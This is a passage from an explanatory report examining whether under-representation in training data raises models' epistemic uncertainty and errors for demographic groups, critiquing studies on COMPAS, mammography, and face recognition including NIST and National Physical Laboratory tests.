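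A 2023 analysis by Wimmer and colleagues, cited in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026), showed that the epistemic part of the entropy split is not highest under complete ignorance. In the earlier example, the group with no data has an epistemic part of 0.28 bits, about half of what two models at 0.9 and 0.1 produce. Grünefeld and colleagues prefer the variance split for this and related reasons, although it puts these two cases in the same order, at 0.083 and 0.16.

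A more serious problem for comparisons between groups is that the two formulas can disagree about which group the model knows less about. Suppose the training data contain 100 people from one group, of whom 50 are adults, and 40 people from another, of whom 38 are. With the same uniform prior as before, no approximation is needed:

| | 50 adults among 100 | 38 adults among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean of the rate | 0.500 | 0.929 |
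| Epistemic part, variance split | 0.0024 | 0.0015 |
| Epistemic part, entropy split (bits) | 0.007 | 0.016 |

The model is more uncertain about the group with 100 people when uncertainty is measured by variance, but more uncertain about the group with 40 when it is measured by entropy. Variance depends on how close the rate is to 50% as well as on the number of examples. Entropy changes faster near 0 and 1, which cancels most of this effect. Both formulas are correct, but comparing groups by variance will sometimes show higher epistemic uncertainty for the better-represented group.

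### Comparisons between groups of people

In *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023) proposed calling a model unfair if its average uncertainty differs between groups, and measured the gap on several datasets. For most of them, they trained a Bayesian neural network by Bayes by Backprop, drew ten sets of weights for each prediction, and split the variance of the predictions into epistemic and aleatoric parts. These datasets included COMPAS, the records of 6,172 criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend, and Adult, a set of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. For D-Vlog, a set of YouTube videos used to predict depression, they trained an ensemble of five networks instead.

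| Groups compared | Examples of each | Ratio of epistemic uncertainty | Ratio of aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black / white | 3,175 / 2,103 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| COMPAS, women / men | 1,175 / 4,997 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| COMPAS, under 25 / over 45 | 1,347 / 1,293 | 4.35 | 3.36 |
| Adult, Black / white | 2,817 / 25,933 | 151 | 1.00 |
| Adult, women / men | 9,872 / 20,380 | 521 | 1.00 |
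| D-Vlog (sound only), women / men | 639 / 322 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| Simulated, widely spread / compact | equal | 2.75 | 0.87 |

Small groups do not always have more epistemic uncertainty. In COMPAS, it is higher for Black defendants than for white defendants and higher for men than for women, although Black defendants and men are the larger groups. Defendants under 25 and those over 45 are almost equally numerous, yet their uncertainty differs more than fourfold.

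Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that Black and male defendants have higher uncertainty because of an imbalance between the outcomes recorded for them, which more data could remedy. But these groups have the most evenly balanced outcomes in the data, since 52% of the Black defendants and 48% of the men reoffended. Their uncertainty is more likely higher because these rates are close to 50%, given how the variance formula works. Dividing the epistemic part by the total roughly corrects for this. It gives about a quarter of one per cent for both Black and white defendants, so the racial gap almost disappears. The gender gap shrinks but remains, at 0.19% for women and 0.29% for men. It is unclear why uncertainty was lower for women, the smaller group, though the network's predictions for them may have drawn on the data about men.

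Kuzucu and colleagues also suspect that biased records of who reoffended raised the uncertainty for some groups, but they did not test this.

Of the three real datasets, Adult is the only one in which the scarcer groups have higher epistemic uncertainty. The direction of the gaps may be right, but their size is hard to believe. White people outnumber Black people nine to one in the data and men outnumber women two to one, but the uncertainty ratio is 151 for race and 521 for sex. These are ratios of tiny numbers (0.0001 to 0.00000006 for sex), and the published figures are inconsistent because total uncertainty is lower than its aleatoric part. The network was also more accurate for the scarcer groups, at 86% for Black people against 77% for white people, which counts against step 4.

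The D-Vlog dataset has twice as many videos by women as by men, but when the network uses only the sound, its predictions still have higher uncertainty for women. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute this to the cutting of every recording at 596 seconds. Videos by depressed women averaged 667 seconds, so they lost the most footage. When the network used both sound and images, the ratio of women's to men's uncertainty was 1.00.

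In one simulation, coverage affected epistemic uncertainty even though the two groups had equally many examples. The network was 95% accurate for each group, but one group's features had a variance of 100 and the other's had a variance of 5. The more widely spread group had 2.75 times the epistemic uncertainty, because uncertainty about a weight matters more when the feature value is large. In another simulation, the two groups had nearly identical epistemic uncertainty, but the network was 93% accurate for one and 74% for the other.

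### Mammograms

*OxEnsemble* (2025) states, citing earlier work, that under-representation leads to higher uncertainty in medical imaging. *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) found more mixed results. Lu and colleagues used about 108,000 mammograms from 33 clinics to train a network to sort breast density into four categories. They ran each test image through the network 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout and repeated the experiment five times.

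In this study, uncertainty was not significantly related to race. White patients made up 80.7% of the data and Asian patients 1.8%, but the variance across runs was 0.0035 for both. It was 0.0039 for Black patients, who made up 13.1%. Hispanic patients, at 3.7% of the data, had the highest variance, 0.0043, and the network also agreed least with radiologists for this group. If this difference is real, group size alone cannot explain it, because two smaller groups had lower uncertainty.

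The relationship with scanner type was moderate. The table shows each type's share, two of the four uncertainty measures that Lu and colleagues compared, and the network's agreement with radiologists, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Scanner | Share of data | Variance across runs (thousandths) | One minus highest probability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
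| Senograph | 55.8% | 3.4 | 0.280 | 0.658 |
| Senoscan | 36.4% | 3.7 | 0.304 | 0.641 |
| ADS | 5.4% | 3.2 | 0.272 | 0.599 |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.9 | 0.270 | 0.551 |

The rarest category has the highest uncertainty when measured by variance and the lowest when measured by one minus the highest probability. The paper treats all its measures as epistemic, but one minus the highest probability doesn't account for disagreement between runs and measures total uncertainty at best. Variance is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, and in this study it was also high for the scanners on which the network did worst. However, the ADS scanners had the lowest variance of all, even though they were rare and had below-average agreement.

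Uncertainty followed rarity most closely for the density categories. The two rare ones, "fatty" (10.8% of images) and "dense" (7.1%), had variances of 4.3 and 5.0, compared with 3.3 and 3.4 for the two common ones. This pattern makes sense because the network had to learn what dense tissue looks like from images of dense tissue, and scanners differ in the images they make. But what it learned about density from white patients may carry over to Asian patients, in which case having few Asian patients would add little uncertainty.

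Some evidence about rare categories does not isolate epistemic uncertainty, however. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that Khan and colleagues, who in 2019 linked rare classes to high uncertainty, including in face verification, used total uncertainty and did not try to split it. A 2023 measure called Class Uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the error rate of each class, stronger than the correlation between error and the number of examples. But it is also based on total uncertainty, as an average of total entropy, so a class can score highly because it is hard to classify.

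### Unusual images

Some studies look at which individual images have the highest uncertainty. Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, altered CIFAR-10 to make colour misleading. They turned 95% of the pictures grey in five of the ten classes and 5% grey in the other five, so 5% of the pictures in each class broke its colour pattern. Using Markov chain Monte Carlo, they found that these exceptions made up 20% of the tenth of the data with the highest epistemic uncertainty and under 2% of the tenth with the lowest.

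Unusual pictures were thus four times as common in the most uncertain tenth as in the data overall. That tenth still contained only 40% of them, and four in five of its pictures were not unusual in this way. Epistemic uncertainty therefore helped find pictures that broke the pattern but could not reliably identify individual ones.

Stone and colleagues then used the hint in training. They multiplied the loss on each picture by

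(1 + σ)^κ

where σ is the standard deviation, across the sampled networks, of the probability given to the correct class, and κ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. With κ = 5, a picture on which the networks agree has a weight of 1, and one with σ = 0.2 has a weight of about 2.5. They recomputed σ several times during training, since a picture can stop being uncertain once the network has learned it.

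The score used on the altered CIFAR-10 measures how far a network's predictions follow colour, with 0 as the ideal. An ordinary network scored 0.074 with 88.5% accuracy, a Bayesian network without weighting scored 0.060 with 88.1%, and one with weighting scored 0.035 with 89.2%, so weighting helped beyond the switch to a Bayesian network. Methods given labels for which pictures were grey did much better, with a score of 0.004 and an accuracy of up to 92.9%. The uncertainty-weighted loss needs no such labels, but the network can overfit heavily weighted pictures because they act like repeated ones.

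They also trained a network to distinguish 20,000 celebrity photographs from 20,000 pictures of other things. On a more diverse set of test faces, weighting narrowed the gaps in detection rates between groups. The evidence that unusual faces had higher uncertainty is much weaker, because it consists of example photographs. The photographs with the lowest uncertainty show mostly lighter-skinned people, well lit and facing the camera. Those with the highest vary in lighting, pose and colouring, and some faces are partly hidden. It is unclear how much skin colour contributed, because there is no count by group.

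Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, reported something similar for a network that labels emotions in photographs of faces. The images with the highest epistemic uncertainty under Monte Carlo dropout included dark-skinned faces, a face turned to one side and a very brightly lit one, even where human annotators almost all agreed on the emotion. The researchers blame the photographs used in the first stage of training, which mostly show white celebrities. This explanation is plausible, but they again chose a handful of examples and did not test it by retraining the network on a more varied set.

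Newer evidence about groups of people is thin. Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI*, audited a medical model on 1,000 simulated patients. They found uncertainty 15.3% higher for patients of rural and primary-care clinics than for those of specialist hospitals, and no significant gap between the sexes. They interpret the rural gap as a sign that the training data represented these patients poorly, but each of the two kinds of facility supplied 30% of the simulated patients. The groups differed in how often medical images were missing, which was 45% of the time for rural patients and 10% for hospital patients. Average uncertainty was 0.741 for patients without images and 0.521 for the rest, so the difference in missing images would by itself produce a gap of about 14%. Nearly all of the reported gap therefore follows from the researchers' assumption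 about missing images, and adding more patients with images missing at the same rates would not remove it. The model was also slightly more accurate for the rural patients, at 85.5% against 82.6%.

### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

If a group's measured epistemic uncertainty is high, an engineer might collect more examples of that group. This only makes sense if the measure reflects missing examples rather than noise. In COMPAS, the estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rise and fall together across comparisons, so it is unclear whether the method separates the two.

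In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy split to twelve methods trained on ImageNet, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and compared how the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the same test images. The rank correlations ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that the two orders are identical. On CIFAR-10, they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. In practice, the two estimates gave nearly the same information.

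A high correlation does not by itself prove that the methods fail, because the exact answers can be correlated too. In the yes-or-no example with the uniform prior, the epistemic share of the variance depends only on the number of examples, so the exact answers have a rank correlation of 1 among groups with equally many examples. Real datasets can add to the correlation, because pictures that confuse people may also be rare. Mucsányi and colleagues found this in ImageNet. By comparing human disagreement about each picture with the models' epistemic estimates, they estimated that it makes a correlation of at most 0.45 unavoidable. The figure is rough, since it relies on the same kind of epistemic estimates that are in doubt, but it would have to be very wrong to account for 0.78, let alone 0.99.

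They also found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the output of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis method's estimate, which measures how far a picture's embedding (the list of numbers by which the network represents it) lies from those of the training pictures. Distance from the training data is close to what coverage means, so the method looks promising for finding poorly covered groups. However, the benchmark tested epistemic uncertainty by having methods recognise distorted pictures, and this method had an unfair advantage because its training included distortions of the same severity. Its lead vanished on stronger distortions. It also could not tell correct predictions from wrong ones among ordinary pictures. The estimate may therefore be no help with step 4, even though it is clearly separate from noise.

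Grünefeld and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Tomov and colleagues found that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become little better than random when the data contain appreciable noise.

Other evidence indicates that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated on some tasks, at least with a small network and simple data. In the emotion study, Ghandeharioun and colleagues checked their estimates against at least ten human labels per picture. Aleatoric uncertainty had a correlation of 0.30 with disagreement among the annotators, and epistemic uncertainty had essentially none (−0.03). In one simulation by Kuzucu and colleagues, groups differed 4.7-fold in aleatoric uncertainty but hardly at all in epistemic uncertainty.

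Some newer methods try to keep epistemic and aleatoric estimates separate by design. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) built a text classifier called CREDENCE that uses different components for the two estimates. The epistemic estimate is the variance among five small prediction modules that share one pre-trained network. The aleatoric estimate is the output of another module, which is trained to predict how much human annotators disagree. On restaurant reviews, the aleatoric estimate from one version of CREDENCE had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the annotators' uncertainty, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary ensemble. Its epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.25 with errors, compared with 0.20 for the ensemble.

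The larger of these gains is less surprising given that CREDENCE was trained on annotator disagreement and the ensemble was not. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that two estimates from different parameters cannot become identical, but the estimates can still be correlated because both depend on the same representation of the text. A correlation with errors also does not establish what the epistemic estimate measures, because ambiguous reviews cause errors too.

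A more direct test, suggested by the definition, is to add training examples from one group and see whether its epistemic or aleatoric estimate falls. Kendall and Gal did this for whole datasets and got mostly encouraging results, while Fellaji and Pennerath got worrying ones. None of the studies of defendants, patients or faces varied the number of examples from a single group while holding the rest of the data fixed. For now, a high epistemic estimate for a group could mean that it has too few examples, that its examples are more varied, that its outcomes are noisier, or that its outcome rate is close to 50%.

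## Underrepresented groups in face recognition

Researchers can test whether scarcity in the training data increases a model's epistemic uncertainty about a group by varying how many of the group's members the data includes and keeping everything else the same. Several teams have done this with face recognition, but they measured errors rather than epistemic uncertainty, so their experiments provide more evidence about steps 2 and 4 of the chain than about step 3.

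### From a photograph to a match

Face recognition has two main uses. Verification compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. Identification compares one photograph, the probe, with a gallery of photographs of known people, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots.

Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, describes the steps that both uses share. Software finds the face in the photograph and aligns it, and a neural network turns the result into an embedding, usually a list of a few hundred numbers. A second step compares two embeddings and returns a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle θ between embeddings a and b:

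similarity = cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system's owner chooses a threshold, and the system reports a match if the score reaches it. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold, and a missed match occurs when two photographs of one person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more missed matches.

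Engineers train the network on a different task, which is to name the person in each of a large number of photographs. As Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, explain, the trained network then serves only to produce embeddings, usually of people who were not in the training data. Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, give the loss that a method called ArcFace uses for a photograph of person y:

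−log( e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / [e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_i)] )

Each person in the training set has their own direction. θ_y is the angle between the photograph's embedding and the direction for person y, θ_i is the angle to the direction for another person i, and the sum covers everyone except y. The constant s sets the scale. The loss falls as θ_y shrinks and the other angles grow, so embeddings of the same person move closer together and embeddings of different people move apart. The margin m is added to θ_y, which makes the task harder. When m is 0.3 radians, this adds about 17 degrees, so the network has to make θ_y smaller to reach the same loss.

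### How scarce training can crowd faces together

The network learns features that help it tell apart the people in its training set. If the set holds thousands of Europeans and a few Indians, the features that most Indian faces share largely distinguish an Indian person from everyone else. Only the other Indians in the set train the network to tell one Indian face from another. If a group supplies 8% of the people in a training set, pairs within the group make up only 0.64% of all pairs (0.08²). If the group supplied 44% of the people, those pairs would make up 19%.

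Wang and Deng report that East Asia and India together supplied 8% of the data in commonly used training datasets but have 44% of the world's people. Developers had built many of these datasets, such as CASIA-WebFace and MS-Celeb-1M, by collecting photographs from websites. East Asians and Indians were therefore underrepresented relative to the world's population, which may differ from the people a particular system is used on. They could also be scarce in absolute terms. Wang and Deng could obtain only about 2,000 Indians and 5,000 Asians from MS-Celeb-1M, which started from a list of 100,000 people.

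A network that has not learned what distinguishes a group's members will give them similar embeddings, so pairs of different people will get high similarity scores. Wang and Deng looked for this crowding in a network trained with ArcFace on CASIA-WebFace. They took 500 people from each of four groups, as labelled in their datasets, and averaged each person's embeddings to get a centre. The table shows the average angle between a photograph's embedding and that person's centre, and the average angle between a person's centre and the nearest other centre in the same group. The last row gives the second angle as a similarity score.

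| | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle to own centre (degrees) | 36.7 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 41.5 |
| Angle to nearest other person (degrees) | 67.7 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 62.9 |
| Similarity to nearest other person | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

At a threshold of 0.55, the centres of typical Asian neighbours would be close enough to match, but those of typical Caucasian neighbours would not. On a second set of test photographs, the angles to a person's own centre were almost the same for all four groups, while the angles to the nearest other person still ranged from 56.5 degrees for Asians to 65.8 for Caucasians. So the groups differed mainly in how close together different people were. Scarcity should produce this pattern, but the angles come only from networks trained on unbalanced data, so they do not show that scarcity was the cause.

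### Similarity scores and uncertainty

A similarity score compares two embeddings from one network. It does not indicate how much the network has learned about faces like the two being compared, or whether another network trained on the same data would place those two equally close together. Estimating this requires several networks, like those Stone and colleagues sampled, or some other uncertainty estimator.

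A lack of information can even raise the similarity score. Grother warns that very small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high scores for different people. In a crowded group, the score may be high because the network has not learned which details matter.

Scores can also be high because two people look alike. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of British police software, included one pair of identical twins. Their scores against each other fell within the range typical for two photographs of one person, although the software never mistook one for the other. More training photographs of the same kind might do little to separate twins, so this uncertainty is largely aleatoric, whereas better training could help with a crowded group. A high score alone does not show which of these problems caused it.

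Developers of face recognition algorithms do not use a common scale for similarity scores. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm returned a score of 6,803.72 and another returned 0.4118. Both scores indicated a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562, a score that about one in 500 such pairs would reach. Scores from different algorithms can be compared by their false match rates, but a rate averaged over everyone can hide large differences between groups.

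### False matches at a single threshold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Grother works, tests commercial algorithms for such differences. In 2019, it found that the accuracy of most algorithms varied between demographic groups. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots, false positives were more common for African American women, though not with every algorithm. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

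The differences remain large. In June 2026, Grother presented results for one algorithm at a single threshold, intended to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same country, the rate was one in 24,000 for Poland, one in 3,700 for India, one in 1,600 for Vietnam and one in 1,550 for Ghana, about 15 times the rate for Poland. The rate between a Pole and a Ghanaian was about one in a million or lower. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the disparities persisted in NIST's latest verification results.

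These rates affect how far anyone should trust a match. Suppose a system compares a photograph of a man with 1,000 men of his age and country, one of whom is him, and always recognises him. The other 999 would produce an average of 0.04 false matches for Poland and 0.64 for Ghana. About 96% of the matches would then be correct for Polish men, but only about 61% for Ghanaian men, even though the threshold is the same. (Some search algorithms do not simply compare the probe with each photograph in turn, so their error rates need separate tests.)

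According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend heavily on photography, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very tall person. False matches happen even with excellent photographs, because an algorithm's scores can be higher for one group than for another. NIST says that underrepresentation in the training data can cause this, and that false matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that has not learned the differences between faces scores them as more alike. But NIST tests finished products, so it cannot vary their training data.

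Some indirect evidence suggests that training data matter. Cherepanova and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Phillips and colleagues in which algorithms from East Asia did better on East Asian faces and algorithms from Western countries did better on Caucasian faces. Local training data are an obvious explanation, but developers in different countries may also have used different methods.

### Taking one group out

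Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, tested the effect of training data directly. They trained one network on about 1.2 million photographs of 28,000 people, divided equally among four groups, and then trained four more networks, leaving out a different group each time. They tested each network on 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. Half the pairs showed the same person twice, and half showed two different people from the same group. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

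| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.92 | 93.30 | 95.67 | 94.02 |
| Without African faces | 80.25 | 92.33 | 94.88 | 93.15 |
| Without Asian faces | 92.30 | 83.97 | 95.22 | 93.32 |
| Without Caucasian faces | 91.93 | 92.78 | 90.88 | 93.10 |
| Without Indian faces | 92.05 | 92.73 | 95.28 | 90.17 |

Removing African faces, a quarter of the training data, raised the network's error rate on pairs of African faces from 7.1% to 19.8%. Error rates for the other groups rose by less than one percentage point, so the smaller dataset cannot explain most of the increase for African faces. This is good evidence that leaving a group out of the training data causes errors on that group, but weaker evidence about the usual case, in which the group is present but scarce.

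The effect also depended on which group was missing. Each group had supplied about 7,000 people, yet accuracy fell by 12.7 points for African pairs, 9.3 for Asian pairs, 4.8 for Caucasian pairs and 3.9 for Indian pairs. What the network learned from the other three groups evidently carried over better to Indian faces than to African ones. As in the earlier regressions, having few examples of a group does less harm when a model can learn more about that group from the others.

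Huber and colleagues also measured which details each network relied on, by removing coarse or fine patterns from the photographs and recording how the scores changed. The network trained without African faces relied even more on coarse patterns for African pairs, and less on moderately fine ones. Perhaps it had not learned the finer details that distinguish African faces. However, the altered photographs were unlike the networks' training images, and the results differed for the network trained without Asian faces.

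### From scarce to balanced

Wang and Deng found a much smaller effect when groups were scarce in the training data but not completely absent. They trained networks on 12,000 people, varying the mixture from 40% Caucasians and 20% each of Indians, Asians and Africans to 70% Caucasians and 10% each of the others. Halving the share of each smaller group reduced accuracy only from 84.17% to 82.97% for Africans, from 84.68% to 84.37% for Asians and from 87.97% to 87.77% for Indians. Caucasian accuracy rose from 89.67% to 90.67%. Including more people from a group did improve accuracy for that group, but the gap between Caucasians and Africans was already 5.5 points with the first mixture and was only 2.2 points wider with the last.

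Cherepanova and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect of scarcity when they trained identification networks on 3,967 celebrities and varied the proportion of women from none to all in steps of 10%. They checked whether the closest photograph in a balanced gallery showed the right person. Accuracy on each sex fell most steeply as its share of the training set approached zero, and adding more people of that sex helped less once they made up about 10%. For most networks, accuracy on women dropped slightly when women were more than 80% of the people in the training set.

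In these experiments, underrepresenting a group in the training data had much less effect than excluding it. But the 10% in Cherepanova and colleagues' training set was still about 400 people, so their result does not mean that 10% is enough in every dataset.

Balancing the training data did not make the networks equally accurate for men and women. The gap closed only when about 90% of the people in the data were women. Even untrained networks with random parameters recognised men more accurately. Scarcity in training cannot explain that result, so something about the photographs or the networks' design must have favoured men before training began. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes lower accuracy for women as the consensus of the research literature, often with both more false matches and more false non-matches.

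Accuracy gaps between races also remained after the training data was balanced. Wang and Deng compared training on two million photographs, with groups in proportion to the world's population, and on 1.3 million photographs, with 7,000 people from each group. These are the accuracies with ArcFace.

| Training data | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World proportions | 97.37 | 95.68 | 94.55 | 93.87 |
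| Equal numbers | 96.18 | 94.67 | 93.72 | 93.98 |

The highest error rate for any group was 2.33 times the lowest when the training data followed world proportions, and 1.65 times the lowest when it had equal numbers from each group. The ratio fell mostly because the network became worse for Caucasians; accuracy for Africans improved by only 0.11 points. The balanced dataset was also smaller, which may explain some of the losses in accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show what balancing does at a fixed size.

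After balanced training, adding blur or noise to the test photographs widened the gap between Caucasians and Africans, so image quality seems to be part of the reason. Using the same balanced data, Wang and Deng also let the ArcFace margin vary for the non-Caucasian groups, which reduced the error ratio from 1.65 to 1.42. Some of the gap therefore depended on the training method rather than the training photographs.

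### When more faces from a group do not help

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021), Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues trained each network on a single group from Wang and Deng's balanced dataset. The rows of the table show the ArcFace network's training group, and the columns show its test group.

| Trained on | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
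|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

A network trained only on Asian faces was less accurate for Asian people than networks trained only on Caucasian or only on African faces, so having more examples from a group is not enough to ensure better accuracy for that group.

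The Asian photographs may have been less useful for training. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces filled more of the picture in the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs, and suggested that this could have affected accuracy. Huber and colleagues, who used the same datasets but cropped and aligned every face, found that including Asian faces raised accuracy for Asian pairs by more than nine points. The most likely explanation is poor coverage, meaning that the dataset had many Asian people but too few photographs like those in the test.

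Gwilliam and colleagues also argue against aiming for equal proportions. They trained networks on 89 mixtures, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. Equal proportions gave accuracies of 71.7% for Africans, 71.7% for Asians, 80.7% for Caucasians and 75.3% for Indians. With 30% Africans and slightly smaller shares of the other groups, the accuracies were 73.0%, 71.8%, 79.3% and 75.2%. Average accuracy barely changed, but the variance between groups fell from 13.5 to 8.2.

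That supports their claim that equal proportions need not give the most equal results, but it doesn't show that a mixture with 30% Africans is particularly good. Similar mixtures gave different variances. One with 28% Africans had a variance of 12.2, and one with 25% Africans and 35% Indians had 6.9. The most even results came from a training set that was 75% Asian and 25% African, with no Caucasians or Indians. Low variance is also a poor goal by itself, since a network that is equally inaccurate for every group has zero variance.

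The effect of adding photographs to a dataset also depends on whether they show new people or people already in it. Gwilliam and colleagues started with ten photographs each of 2,500 people per group, then added 12,500 photographs from one group. Adding five photographs of each existing person in that group improved accuracy more than adding ten photographs each of 1,250 new people, with one exception among the pairings of training and test groups. The number of people from a group is therefore an incomplete measure of how well a dataset represents that group.

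### Beards

Facial hair is easier to study than race because the same man can appear with and without it. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair. They trained networks on 12 photographs of each man, changing only the mixture of clean-shaven and bearded ones, along with a fixed set of photographs of women. They measured how well each network separated pairs showing one man from pairs showing two:

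d′ = (average score for one man − average score for two men) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

The standard deviations of the scores for the two kinds of pair are σ₁ and σ₂. A higher d′ means better recognition. Ozturk and colleagues tested the networks on photographs of African American and Caucasian men taken under controlled conditions.

| Training photographs of men | African American, both shaven | African American, both bearded | Caucasian, both shaven | Caucasian, both bearded |
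|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.17 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 5.36 |
| Half and half | 5.18 | 6.00 | 5.34 | 5.65 |
| All with facial hair | 5.12 | 5.91 | 5.16 | 5.50 |

Training on both kinds of photograph helped somewhat but didn't remove the differences between hairstyles. Even networks trained without any bearded men recognised bearded African American men better than clean-shaven ones. A beard may be a useful clue to identity when both photographs show it. When only one photograph showed a beard, recognition was much worse for Caucasian men, with a d′ of 5.00 after balanced training.

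Facial hair also changed which racial group was recognized more accurately. After balanced training, recognition was better for Caucasians when the men were clean-shaven in both photographs and better for African Americans when both photographs showed facial hair. In Ozturk and colleagues' test set, 83% of the photographs of African American men showed facial hair, compared with 60% of those of Caucasian men. Comparing the two groups across all the photographs would therefore mix the effects of race and facial hair. Far more training data raised accuracy for every combination, but the gaps between facial hairstyles also grew.

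### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) carried out an unusually detailed test for the Home Office, the interior ministry. Its October 2025 report covers Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, the software that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The 401 test subjects, aged 12 to 76, came from acting agencies and the police cadets. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people.

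NPL searched for these people in a gallery of about 180,000 police photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. This balance mattered because a group with more people in the gallery has more chances of a false match. Cherepanova and colleagues found that adding people of one sex to the gallery lowered accuracy for that sex, while adding them to the training set usually raised it. If the gallery and training set have the same imbalance, these effects can partly cancel and make an unequal system look fair.

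In 3,513 searches, the gallery held another photograph of the subject. Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them. The other 3,914 searches were for people not in the gallery, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the results by group. A hit means the right person was one of the top two candidates and scored above the threshold.

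| Group | Hit rate at 0.9 | Hit rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 5.5% |
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.04% |
| Asian women | 96.9% | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

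At a threshold of 0.9, no group had any false positives, but the overall hit rate was 91.9%, compared with 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8. At 0.7, false positives occurred in 71.6% of searches for Black women and 8.4% of searches for white men. The false positive rate also differed by age, and at 0.8 it was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

The large gaps are statistically significant, but the exact ratios between the rates are very uncertain. For white subjects, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, at 0.04%, as expected if a single person had produced all the false positives. For Black women, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. The claim that the software is 100 times worse for Black women than for white women is unreliable because one more false positive could have doubled the rate for white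 women and halved the ratio.

Scarcity alone does not explain the pattern either. Asian subjects had the highest hit rate and many false positives, which suggests that their scores were generally higher. With a threshold of 0.85 for Asian subjects, the hit rate would have been 99.2% and the false positive rate 0.2%, close to the results for white subjects at 0.8. Much of the disadvantage for Asian subjects therefore came from using the same threshold for everyone rather than from an inability to tell Asian faces apart.

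At a threshold of 0.85, Black women would have had a false positive rate of 1.2% and a hit rate of 98.0%, still somewhat worse than the results for white women at 0.8. Black men had few false positives at 0.8 and the lowest hit rate at 0.9, the opposite of what crowding should produce. A shortage of Black faces in training would have to affect women and men very differently to explain both results.

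NPL used a balanced gallery and photographs taken under similar conditions, which removes some other explanations. But it tested a finished product without varying the training data, so it could not isolate the effect of that data. Differences in the faces themselves, differences in how the company trained the network and remaining differences in the photographs could all have contributed.

### Who becomes a suspect

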